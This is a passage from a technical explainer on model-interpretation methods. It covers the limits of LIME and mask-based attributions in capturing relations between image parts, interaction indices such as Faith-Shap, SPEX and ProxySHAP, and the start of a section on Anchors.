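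Burger also explained predictions for 250 people in US census data and varied how LIME drew its altered rows. The coefficients changed without a comparable change in the fit, much as in Patel's experiment. Both of Burger's experiments used numerical or tabular data instead of image masks, but the score is still an average over a sample.

### Whether classifiers are nearly additive close to an input

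The remaining defence of a weighted sum is that a complicated classifier may behave almost like one in a small enough neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that linear explanations worked quite well for several black boxes in their experiments.

A picture divided into 50 parts has 51 masks that remove at most one part. A surrogate with 50 weights and a constant can match all 51 outputs exactly, whatever the classifier does. The default kernel came close to this situation in the two-part example, which is why AND and matching both had nearly perfect scores. A good fit that close to the input is not evidence that the parts act independently, because interactions appear only when at least two parts are missing.

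Farther from the input, how well a weighted sum fits depends on the task. Kang and colleagues tested LIME on 10,000 random masks per input, with about half the words or sentences missing. For film reviews, R² averaged 0.83 for texts of 8 to 15 words and fell to 0.59 for the longest ones. R² was between 0.29 and 0.46 for DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic, and between 0.38 and 0.53 for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles.

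LIME's kernel is not the main reason for these scores, since a fit that weighted all masks equally did no better in most groups. Interactions between words account for much of the variance that the weighted sum misses. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, adding terms for pairs of words raised R² from 0.67 to 0.90.

More queries do not improve the fit of a weighted sum much. Butler and colleagues found that the fit levelled off as they added masks, both for text and for CLIP with image patches. Sentiment in short reviews is fairly close to additive, but that result does not carry over to other tasks.

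A few extra queries can often distinguish rules that look the same on a map. For the two screws, the four masks in the first table are enough. If LIME has highlighted five parts, the analyst can query all 32 combinations of them while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. An output that drops when any one of the five is missing suggests an AND rule, and one that drops only when all five are missing suggests an OR rule. This works only if LIME has highlighted the right parts, so the analyst would miss a matching rule whose parts both received a weight of zero.

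## Why removing parts cannot reveal relations between them

Querying every combination of the highlighted parts can distinguish an AND rule from an OR rule, but it does not help with the picture of the green and blue squares, because removing parts never changes where a square is.

### Two rules that agree on every masked copy

Let f₁ be a classifier that outputs 1 if the green square is left of the blue one and 0 otherwise. Let f₂ output 1 if both squares are present, wherever they are. Suppose that removed cells take on the red of the ground. (LIME's default replacement, the cell's own average colour, would leave every cell unchanged.)

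| Picture | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Both squares, as in the original | 1 | 1 |
| Green square only | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square only | 0 | 0 |
| Neither square | 0 | 0 |
| Both squares, swapped | 0 | 1 |

The first four rows show every picture that masks can produce. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ masks for 64 cells, but they yield only four different pictures because painting a red cell red changes nothing. On all four, both classifiers output z_green × z_blue, the product of the two squares' digits in the mask. The classifiers give different outputs on the swapped picture in the last row, but no mask produces that picture.

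A surrogate fitted to masks is therefore the same for f₁ and f₂, whatever its form, be it a weighted sum, a decision tree, or even a complete list of the outputs. The fidelity score does not reveal the problem, because a surrogate that multiplies the two digits fits both classifiers perfectly. Here the data do not contain the difference between the classifiers, whereas in the previous section's screw example the masks did separate AND from OR, and the weighted sum lost the difference.

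The masks also cover very little of what the classifiers do. One green and one blue square can occupy the grid in 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways. If "left" means any column farther to the left, f₁ outputs 1 for 1,792 of them and f₂ outputs 1 for all of them. The classifiers disagree on the other 2,240, none of which appear in the masked copies. Other rules fit the masked copies equally well, such as "both squares are in the same row" or "the squares are exactly three columns apart".

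### The argument in general

If two classifiers give the same output on every masked copy of an input, then an explanation method that uses only those outputs receives the same numbers for both, so with the same random seed it returns the same explanation.

This applies to many methods besides LIME. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* that 26 methods follow one scheme. Each method defines how to remove parts and which behaviour of the model to record. Together, these assign a number u(S) to every set S of remaining parts, and the method then summarises those numbers. Occlusion, for example, removes one part at a time, while RISE averages the outputs for each part over the random masks that keep it. If two classifiers have the same u, every such summary is the same for both.

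Two trained networks would rarely agree exactly on every masked copy, but near agreement has almost the same effect. If their outputs on these copies never differ by more than 0.02, their LIME weights under a wide kernel cannot differ by more than 0.04, which is too little for any reader to infer a spatial rule.

The argument depends on how the method fills in the removed cells. KernelSHAP usually uses values from other inputs, so some of its altered pictures may contain a green square in a new place. f₁ and f₂ can disagree on those pictures and so get different attributions. But each explanation is still a list of one number per cell, which does not express a relation between cells.

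In a longer version of their paper, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert and colleagues trace removal back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case that has some factor with an otherwise identical case that lacks it. This method works well for testing whether the blue square matters. The relation between the squares is harder to isolate, because removing either square destroys both the relation and the pair. To test the relation alone, the analyst has to keep both squares and change their order.

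Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a related result about attributions that, like Shapley values, are linear and add up to the change in output. For moderately rich classes of models, such attributions can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The theorem covers SHAP and integrated gradients but not ordinary LIME, whose weights need not add up. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what one wants to know, because querying the model repeatedly can then work better than a complex attribution method, as with the two squares, where one query with the swapped picture is enough.

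### Five kinds of content that masks miss

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, list five kinds of information that highlighting leaves out. (DNNs are deep neural networks, and ILP is inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples.) Their examples concern what a reader can see in a map. For each kind, it is also possible to construct two classifiers that agree on every masked copy:

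| Content | Picture to explain | Strict rule | Loose rule | Picture that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute value | Face with eyes wide open | Eyes wide open | Eyes visible | Face with eyes shut |
| Negation | Person holding a flower | Person and no weapon | Person | Person holding a weapon |
| Quantification | Wheel rim with three tiny blowholes | Rim with every blowhole under 0.5 mm | Any rim | Rim with a 0.7 mm blowhole |
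| Relation | House with three windows side by side | Three windows side by side | Three windows | Tower with three stacked windows |
| Recursion | Stones in order of increasing size | At least two stones, each larger than the one before | At least two stones | The same stones with two swapped |

The pairs depend on treating each object, including the pair of eyes, as a single part and on using a replacement that does not look like another eye, weapon or blowhole. Dividing the objects into smaller parts could produce masked copies on which the rules differ, such as a face with half an eye, but it would still not produce a shut eye.

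A mask can hide the eyes in an image, but it cannot change their attributes, such as whether they are open or closed. The same problem arises when a classifier distinguishes species of birds. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) notes that maps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so the maps for different birds look almost identical. The maps do not show whether the model relied on colour, texture, the shape of a body part or the position of the parts.

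Editing an attribute directly can answer such questions. Besides recolouring a mole, Hryniewska and colleagues enlarged one with their tool's expansion setting at 1.4, which made melanoma the most probable class at 52.86%. Digitally removing hairs from the picture also made melanoma the most probable class. The classifier was only 64.6% accurate across seven classes, so these edits are better evidence about its weaknesses than about moles.

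**Negation.** No masked copy of the person with the flower contains a weapon, so the strict rule never outputs 0 while the person is visible. Both classifiers therefore get a map that highlights the person.

Real image networks use the absence of features. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) examined the channels, or internal feature detectors, in the last layers of networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In the network ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random patch. With patches from the images that activated the channel least, it fell to 0.03. In some channels that respond to one dog breed, features of a similar breed suppressed the activation. A map that highlights parts of a Border Collie photo cannot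 highlight the missing features of a Leonberger, even if their absence helped the network to decide.

**Quantification.** Suppose a classifier outputs 1 (accept) when every blowhole, a small cavity in the cast metal, in a rim is under 0.5 mm. Removing blowholes from an accepted rim leaves the output at 1, so they get no weight, although the inspection is about their size. A rejected rim with a 0.7 mm blowhole would be more informative, because removing that blowhole changes the output. Even then, the map would not show whether the limit is 0.5 or 0.6 mm.

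As with the squares, removing any of the windows turns both classifiers' outputs to 0, and only rearranging the windows distinguishes the two rules.

A recursive rule refers to itself. For example, a row of stones is in order if the first stone is smaller than the second and the rest of the row is also in order. This rule covers rows of any length, while a map assigns weights only to the stones in one picture. Removing stones from an ordered row cannot reveal the ordering either, because the remaining stones are still in order.

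### The sepia photograph

LIME's result for Ribeiro and colleagues' "retro" classifier, which responds to sepia tone, depends on what fills the masked superpixels. If the classifier uses only the average colour of the whole photograph, filling a superpixel with its own average colour does not change that average, so every masked copy gets the same output and every weight is zero. LIME would return the same blank map for a classifier that labels every photograph "retro".

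Replacing a patch with neutral grey makes the photograph less sepia. If the output is proportional to the sepia area and the photograph has 50 patches of equal size, each patch gets a weight of 0.02. LIME's usual display would then highlight five patches, and which five would depend on sampling noise. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) points out that a fixed masking colour assumes that the classifier is neutral towards that colour. A classifier that responds to tone violates this assumption.

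An experienced analyst might infer from a map with nearly equal weights everywhere that the classifier responds to something spread over the whole picture. That could be sepia, but it could also be film grain, blur or low contrast. Converting the photograph to ordinary colour or to black and white would test the sepia explanation directly.

### Four places where content is lost

Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that both the parts and the weighted sum limit what LIME can express. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, divide surrogate methods into a representation of the data, a way of sampling and a way of generating the explanation, and warn that the choice made for each can limit the others. Adding the display, as Knab and colleagues do, gives four places where content can disappear:

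| Place | What LIME allows | Example of a loss | What would recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary of parts | Superpixels as they appear in the photograph | Sepia tone, which belongs to no single superpixel | A feature for overall tone |
| Alterations | Keeping or replacing a part | Whether green must be left of blue | A picture with the squares swapped |
| Formula | One weight per part | Both screws under the matching rule, which get weights of zero | A term for the pair of screws |
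| Picture shown | Coloured patches | The difference between AND and OR with equally weighted masks, which survives only in the constant | Printing the whole formula |

Information lost at one step cannot be recovered at a later one. Printing the whole formula would not help with the squares, because the formula is the same for both classifiers, and replacing the weighted sum with a better one would not help either. Even if the alterations include a swap, a surrogate with only one presence weight per square gives the regression the same input for the original and the swapped picture, since both squares are present in each. To distinguish the two pictures, the surrogate also needs a way to describe how the squares are arranged.

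An analyst who suspects that the classifier follows one of two particular rules can compare the rules' outputs on the masked copies to find where the difference between them is lost. If the outputs differ on some masked copy, the data contain the difference, and the formula or the display has hidden it. If they agree on every masked copy, the analyst needs to alter the input in other ways to tell the rules apart.

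### Four replies in defence of maps

A map is meant only to show where the important parts are. According to Sokol and colleagues, LIME tests whether removing a given superpixel or word would change the classification. By that standard, the map of the two squares succeeds, since it marks the places that matter. Sometimes an auditor needs only the location. Snow behind a husky or a printed code on a document is suspicious however the classifier uses it.

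This defence holds for tasks where the possible mistakes are in different places from the right evidence. In *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) similarly say that maps are expressive enough when the question is whether simple features are present, but are limited when several properties of a region or the arrangement of features matter. For example, a vase and a teapot may both have a handle and a spout. The defence also gives up part of LIME's original aim. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations to give a qualitative understanding of how an input's components relate to the prediction, which is more than a list of places provides.

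**Viewers supply the relation.** Because the map is overlaid on the picture, viewers can see that the highlighted green square is left of the highlighted blue one. *CE-FAM* (2025) describes it as a limitation that maps only highlight regions and leave the user to interpret them. The relation a viewer sees in the picture may not be the one the classifier uses. The squares are also in the same row and three columns apart, and the map does not show which of these facts matters to the classifier.

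People are likely to assume that a network recognises objects by the arrangement of their parts, as people do. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this assumption with pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. The patches might form a wolf in one arrangement, for example, and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair, which would happen less than 2% of the time by chance.

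Scores varied widely among the 86 networks. Two networks of the same design, ViT-B/16, had similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (76.35% and 74.96%) but very different scores. The first, trained only on labelled images, recognised both pictures in 23.61% of pairs. The second, SigLIP, trained to match images with text, did so in 77.78%. A viewer who sees a highlighted wolf therefore has much better grounds for thinking that SigLIP used the wolf's overall shape than that the first network did.

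Researchers can also try to measure direction in the maps themselves. *CREG* (2026) studies models that answer whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another, and measures how the highlighted area is distributed around the reference object. Such a measure needs a control, because a map that highlights an object on the left will lean left even if the model only detected that object.

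One reply is that several maps can be compared, and this works well for absences. If LIME explains the class "unarmed person" on a picture of someone with a weapon, removing the weapon raises the output, so the weapon gets a negative weight. Hesse and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison. They trained a small network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. For the output "no green pixel", the map for an image without a green pixel highlighted only pixels of other colours, while the map for an image with one gave the green pixel a negative attribution.

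They then showed why this matters in a skin-cancer classifier. In their training data, every benign picture contained a coloured patch and no malignant picture did. Penalising the network for using the patch as evidence of "benign" was not enough, because it could still treat the missing patch as evidence of "malignant". When the researchers put patches on malignant pictures, the network recognised only 17% of them as malignant. Penalising both uses of the patch raised this to 43%. On pictures without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. The second penalty roughly doubled the amount of computation, which also grows with the number of classes.

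Comparing maps helps less with relations. On the swapped picture, f₁ outputs 0 under every mask, so its map is blank, while f₂'s map still highlights two squares. The maps differ, but the outputs for the unmasked picture already showed that the classifiers differ. The blank map does not show that f₁ outputs 0 because of the squares' order, since removing parts of the picture cannot restore that order.

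Comparing many maps by eye is also impractical. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) summarises them in tables that show how strongly named segments, such as the eyes of chihuahuas, influence the predictions. These tables can show when a classifier relies on backgrounds or watermarks across many pictures. But a table with one entry for eyes and one for noses does not show whether the prediction depends on the eyes being above the nose.

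**A linear model can represent a relation if the relation is one of its features.** An analyst can add a feature that equals 1 when the green square is left of the blue one. A linear model with a weight of 1 on this feature and 0 on everything else matches f₁ exactly.

However, the new feature does not help without new alterations. On the four masked pictures it takes the values 1, 0, 0 and 0, as does a feature for "both squares are present". The regression therefore cannot distinguish the two features, and a ridge penalty would divide the weight equally between them for both f₁ and f₂. Adding the swapped picture to the data makes them distinguishable, because they take different values on it.

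The analyst also has to think of the right relation in advance. *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (2018) studies networks whose inputs are yes-or-no features built from relations that experts supply. Even there, several logical explanations can predict a network's local behaviour equally well, and the paper uses experts' judgements of relevance to choose among them. For images, the number of possible features grows quickly. With 50 parts and only two relations, "left of" and "above", there are 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900, nearly five times LIME's default number of queries. Restricting the relations to the five highest-ranked parts reduces this to 40, but it works only if those five include the parts that matter.

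## Adding interaction terms

A weighted sum cannot represent the joint effect of the two screws because it has no term for the pair. An analyst can add a term that counts only when both screws are present. With enough such terms, a surrogate can match any classifier exactly on every mask, but there are soon too many possible terms to estimate or read.

### Every function of masks is a sum over subsets

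With a pair term, the surrogate for two parts is

g = a₀ + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + a₁₂z₁z₂

It has four coefficients, and there are four masks. The empty picture fixes a₀, since every other term is zero there. Adding part 1 alone fixes a₁, and adding part 2 alone fixes a₂. The full picture then fixes the last coefficient:

a₁₂ = f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00)

The three bracket classifiers come out as follows:

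| Rule | Exact formula |
|---|---|
| AND | z₁z₂ |
| OR | z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ |
| Matching | 1 − z₁ − z₂ + 2z₁z₂ |

The formulas are all different, and the kernel width no longer matters because the fit is exact.

The same procedure works for any number of parts. Every subset S of the parts gets a coefficient a(S), which counts when the mask keeps all of S. Going from the emptiest mask to the fullest, each mask introduces exactly one new coefficient, which makes up whatever difference remains. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give the general formula, known as the Möbius transform:

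a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here f(T) is the output when only the parts in T are present.

An image divided into 60 parts has 1,770 pairs of parts, 34,220 triples and about 10¹⁸ subsets in all. LIME queries the classifier 1,000 times by default, so it gets fewer outputs than there are pairs.

### Ways to keep the number of terms down

If the picture has few parts, the analyst can query the classifier on every mask. Ten parts have 1,024 masks, about as many as LIME queries by default, and querying them all gives every coefficient exactly. Merging superpixels into larger parts may therefore be the way to study interactions with the fewest queries, provided the merged parts still separate what the analyst wants to compare.

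A more common solution is to limit interaction terms to pairs, or to pairs and triples, of features. Knab and colleagues list a LIME variant that fits a quadratic surrogate. On binary masks, this adds only pairwise terms, because squaring a zero or a one leaves it unchanged.

How much a limit on size loses depends on the rule. For a rule that needs p parts at once, with all masks counting equally, the variance of the output divides equally among the 2^p − 1 non-empty subsets of those parts, so R² is the fraction of these subsets that the surrogate may use:

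| Parts required | Single parts only | With pairs | With pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Pairwise interaction terms help a great deal when a rule involves three or four parts, but they do almost nothing when the segmentation has cut an object into ten pieces and all ten must be present for the classifier to recognize it.

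The remaining option, used by SPEX and ProxySPEX, is to allow large combinations of features but assume that only a few of them matter.

### Interaction indices

The coefficient a₁₂ compares pictures in which every other part is missing. If a picture has 60 parts, these images are nearly blank, and the two parts may affect the classifier's output differently than they would in a normal picture. An interaction index averages the comparison over pictures that keep different sets of the other parts.

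For parts i and j and a set T of other parts, the quantity to average is

f(T, i and j) − f(T and i) − f(T and j) + f(T)

The interaction between two parts i and j is positive if they add more together than separately, and negative if their contributions overlap. The Shapley interaction index treats i and j as one block. For each ordering of this block and the other parts, it measures the interaction given the set T of parts that come before the block, then averages over all orderings.

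This index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single parts. Those values already sum to the whole change in output, so adding the pair terms makes the total differ from that change. For AND, each screw gets 1/2 and the pair gets 1, for a total of 2, although adding both screws raises the output by only 1.

Faith-Shap restores the total. It fits single parts and combinations up to a chosen size in one regression, using KernelSHAP's weights and its two exact conditions on the full and the empty mask. Tsai and colleagues proved that, among indices that come from such a best fit, this is the only one with four properties:

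- Linearity: averaging two networks averages their terms, as with LIME's weights.
- Symmetry: parts that the classifier treats alike get equal terms.
- Dummy: a part that never affects the output gets zero, as does every combination containing it.
- Efficiency: all the terms together add up to the change from the empty picture to the full one.

The Shapley interaction index satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms, but not efficiency. Faith-Banzhaf fits the surrogate's main effects and interaction terms with all masks weighted equally. It does not satisfy efficiency either, but it fits more closely on typical random masks.

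| | AND | OR | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index: each screw | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index: the pair | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Faith-Shap up to pairs: each screw | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Faith-Shap up to pairs: the pair | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Change from empty to full picture | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both indices separate the three rules. Their values for the pair match here, but in other cases they can differ even in sign. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, eleven people work on a task that nobody can do alone. Once at least two take part, each person adds 1 and each pair subtracts 0.1 through friction. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the values used to build the example. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair exactly zero. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each person zero, because it counts only what a single member achieves alone, and gives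 each pair +0.1.

Faith-Shap can produce misleading negative terms when the size limit is too low. If a classifier needs three parts at once and the surrogate stops at pairs, each pair gets 1/2 and each single part gets −1/6, although adding a part never lowers the output. The negative terms only correct for pair terms that are too large, so a user would be wrong to read them as evidence against the class.

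Pair terms also show where the weights of a plain weighted sum come from. For masks that keep each part with probability q, Baniecki and colleagues calculate a part's weight by adding q times the sum of its pair coefficients to the part's own coefficient. For the screws, this gives the same weights as Marichal and Mathonet's formula. Because a weighted sum includes each pair's effect in the weights of its members, readers can't recover that effect from the weights alone.

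### How SPEX finds a few terms among many

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, searches for combinations without listing them all. Kang and colleagues built it for language models, but it needs only masks and outputs, so it also works on images. It writes the classifier's output in Fourier form, as a sum of terms that switch between plus and minus:

f = Σ F(S) × (−1)^(number of parts in S that the mask keeps)

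Let s be −1 for a screw that is present and +1 for one that is missing. The three rules then become

| Rule | Fourier form |
|---|---|
| AND | ¼ − ¼s₁ − ¼s₂ + ¼s₁s₂ |
| OR | ¾ − ¼s₁ − ¼s₂ − ¼s₁s₂ |
| Matching | ½ + ½s₁s₂ |

The matching rule has no single terms at all, which is why an equal-weight surrogate gives both of its screws zero.

The Fourier form is less sensitive to noise than the subset form. The subset coefficient of five parts adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so an error of 0.01 in each could add up to 0.32. A Fourier coefficient is a signed average of the outputs over all masks, so the same errors could shift it by at most 0.01. Once SPEX has found the Fourier terms, a formula converts them into subset coefficients or any of the indices above.

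For a picture in 60 parts, the search goes like this:

1. Draw eight random masks and combine them in all 256 possible ways. Query the classifier with the results.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. This produces 256 totals, each of which lumps together the coefficients of about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ subsets. If only a few coefficients are large, many totals contain just one of them.
3. Identify the subset behind each large coefficient. To do this, repeat the 256 queries with certain parts flipped throughout, so that kept parts are missing and missing parts are kept. The coefficient changes sign if its subset contains an odd number of the flipped parts, so every repeat answers one yes-or-no question about the subset.
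4. Subtract each coefficient found from the other totals that contain it. This may leave another large coefficient on its own, so return to step 3 until nothing new turns up.

Flipping one part at a time would take 60 repeats. SPEX uses 35, taken from a BCH code, a scheme for correcting errors in digital messages. The decoder can recover the subset even if some of the signs are wrong, as long as the wrong signs and the parts in the subset total no more than five. SPEX also collects the data three times with different random masks, because two large coefficients that share a total in one set will probably fall into different totals in another. This takes 3 × 256 × 36 = 27,648 queries in total.

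The assumption that few terms matter has some support. *Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) ran SPEX on scores for proteins and found that relatively few coefficients gave a high R², with most of the variance in small combinations. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also reports very sparse interactions in language models. But these results don't guarantee that few terms matter for a particular classifier, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when the assumption doesn't hold.

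### Fidelity against LIME and SHAP

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews and on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and DROP. A small language model, DistilBERT, judged the reviews, and Llama 3.2 3B answered the questions. Every method learned from the same number of masks, and R² again comes from fresh random ones:

| Task | Number of parts | SHAP | LIME | Faith-Shap, pairs | Faith-Banzhaf, pairs | SPEX |
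|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (words) | 32–63 | −0.25 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews (words) | 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 |
| DROP (words) | 32–63 | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP (words) | 512–1,023 | −0.23 | 0.46 | – | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 8–15 | −1.09 | 0.38 | −19.14 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 32–63 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
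| HotpotQA (sentences) | 64–127 | −0.31 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.63 |

The dashes mark inputs for which listing every pair took too much computation.

SPEX beats the weighted sums everywhere. Its lead over plain pair terms is much smaller, and the pairs did slightly better on HotpotQA questions with 32 to 63 sentences. SPEX's main advantage is that it still runs on long inputs, but it can waste queries on short ones. Kang and colleagues list 21,504 queries for inputs with 12 to 36 parts. An input with 14 parts has only 16,384 masks, so testing every mask would take fewer queries and give an exact answer.

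SHAP's scores are very low partly because the test does not suit it. The test uses random masks, almost all of which keep about half the parts, while KernelSHAP's regression puts most of its weight on nearly full and nearly empty masks. The same mismatch affects Faith-Shap. Testing on random masks also means that SPEX's high scores are for heavily masked inputs, and that its terms are no more local than LIME's.

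Kang and colleagues also checked SPEX's combinations against the sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. SPEX recovered more of them than Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf with triples. In one text of 128 sentences, its strongest triple was exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked only which sentences were necessary, not how they work together. The comparison is therefore better evidence that SPEX finds the right sentences than that those sentences interact.

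### ProxySPEX and boosted trees

Tens of thousands of queries per explanation is too many for a large model. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many for the same fidelity, because it also assumes that if a large combination matters, smaller combinations of the same parts usually matter too.

Butler and colleagues start with ordinary random masks and fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the ones before it. The trees are an intermediate step that the user never sees. The method converts each tree exactly into Fourier terms, working upwards from its leaves. At a split on part i, half the sum of the two branches gives the terms without i, and half their difference gives the terms with i.

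The tree for the AND rule, for example, splits first on whether screw 1 is present. If screw 1 is missing, the output is 0. If it is present, the output depends on screw 2 and has the Fourier form ½ − ½s₂. Half the sum of the two branches is ¼ − ¼s₂. Half their difference, "missing" minus "present", is −¼ + ¼s₂. Adding the half-sum to the half-difference multiplied by s₁ gives the formula for AND in the table above.

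The last step keeps the strongest terms, about 200 in the researchers' tests, and optionally estimates their coefficients again by regression.

Trees find combinations by splitting on one part and then on another. This works well if the first split already improves the fit. Under the matching rule it doesn't, because neither screw has any effect on average, so a tree that chooses its splits greedily may never start with either. Boosted trees did poorly when Butler and colleagues tested them on artificial functions made of ten combinations of five parts and no smaller terms. SPEX doesn't need smaller combinations to have an effect, so it is the safer choice when an analyst suspects a rule of this kind and can run the queries it requires.

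The tests covered film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA texts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs. The number of queries ranged from 2 to 8 times n log₂ n, where n is the number of parts, or roughly 700 to 2,800 queries for 60 parts. ProxySPEX's fidelity was about 15 to 25% higher on average than that of a weighted sum fitted with the lasso. At these budgets, SPEX often did no better than the weighted sum. ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on reviews and five times as fast on photographs, a smaller saving than in queries because the trees also take time to fit.

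### Results on images and the methods of 2026

The captioned photographs came from MS-COCO, a standard collection, and the model was CLIP. Each photograph had 48 patches, and the caption's words brought the total to 60 to 85 parts. ProxySPEX again fitted the outputs better than a weighted sum did.

Kang and colleagues divided a photograph of a dog with a basketball into a grid of six by eight cells, blurred cells to remove them, and recorded the probability that a vision-language model assigned to its original answer, "A dog playing with a basketball." SHAP highlighted the dog and the ball separately. SPEX found positive terms between cells on the dog and cells on the ball, and negative terms between different parts of the dog, since one visible part of a dog makes another less necessary.

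*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) presents ProxySHAP, the main successor to ProxySPEX, as a faster and more accurate way to use boosted trees. ProxySPEX converts the trees to a Fourier form, which can take exponentially longer as they get deeper. ProxySHAP avoids this conversion by calculating an interaction index directly from the leaves, which stays quick for deep trees. Two parts can have a non-zero interaction only if some path through a tree tests both, so most pairs can be ignored.

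ProxySHAP can also correct for the trees' mistakes. It subtracts their predictions from the classifier's outputs, estimates the interactions in what is left, and adds these to the result. The correction is noisy, and the noise grows quickly with the number of parts and the size of the combinations. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP came closer to the true interaction values than ProxySPEX and an established regression method, often by a wide margin. Many of the tabular tests explained models that were themselves boosted trees, which may favour the method, but it also did better on image, language and graph networks. The true values for CLIP are unknown, so the researchers tested the explanations by removing and restoring parts in order of importance for 200 captioned photographs, each with about 60 to 72 parts. ProxySHAP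 did better than both ProxySPEX and the pair regression of Baniecki and colleagues with budgets from 1,000 to 100,000 queries. In the CLIP test, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the explanations. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the pair regression to a medical relative of CLIP.

### Reading and testing an interaction

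The sign of a pair term does not show whether the two parts together support the class, so the user has to add up all the terms that apply. Under OR, the pair term is −1 although both screws support acceptance, and under matching it is +2 although either screw alone causes a rejection. Raw Fourier terms are even harder to read because the meaning of their sign depends on whether the combination has an odd or even number of parts, so they should be converted first.

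The best use of an interaction is to suggest an experiment. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes one using a harmless version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini gave the right answer only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the failures to the two occurrences of "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little. SPEX found a combination of four words, made up of both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four with synonyms, the failures almost disappeared. Replacing four other words as a control would have made the test stronger, but it still showed an effect that weights for single words had not suggested.

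Interaction terms can make a surrogate too long to read easily. SPEX's surrogates contained about 150 terms on average for reviews of 32 to 63 words and about 370 for reviews of 8 to 15 words, many more terms than words in both cases. Both research teams concede that interactions are also harder to take in than single weights. A display can be limited to the strongest five or ten terms, but a fidelity score for 200 terms does not apply to those ten. The analyst should recalculate R² for the terms that the user sees.

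Sometimes the list is long only because the formula suits the rule badly. The rule "all five parts are present" needs one subset term, while "at least one of the five is present" needs 31, with alternating signs. Butler and colleagues give a conversion to OR terms, which count when at least one of their parts is present. With OR terms, the second rule needs only one term, but the first needs 31. A classifier that uses both kinds of rule therefore needs a long list with either type of term.

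### Which parts, but not in what arrangement

Interaction terms can show which parts act together and whether they reinforce or replace one another, but not how the parts must be arranged. Masks never move a square, so the exact expansion for the green and blue squares is a single pair term whether or not the classifier requires green to be left of blue.

The positive interaction terms in the dog and basketball example are similarly ambiguous. Kang and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the model understands the dog to be playing with the ball, but a model that outputs "playing with" whenever it detects a dog and a ball, even at opposite ends of the picture, could produce the same terms. Distinguishing the two would require moving the ball away from the dog and checking whether the model still outputs "playing with".

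## Trees and if-then rules in place of a weighted sum

A surrogate that is a weighted sum of terms for subsets of parts needs 31 terms to express "at least one of these five parts is present", although the rule fits in one short sentence. Several methods therefore replace the sum with if-then rules or a decision tree. They keep the rest of LIME's procedure much the same, and usually still describe images and text as parts that are either present or absent.

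### Anchors

An anchor is an if-then rule that is enough by itself to keep the prediction almost always the same. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced the method in *Anchors*, two years after LIME. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", their rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts positive sentiment. LIME gave "not" a positive weight in this sentence, which could lead a reader to wrongly expect the same in "not good". The anchor applies only to sentences that contain both "not" and "bad".

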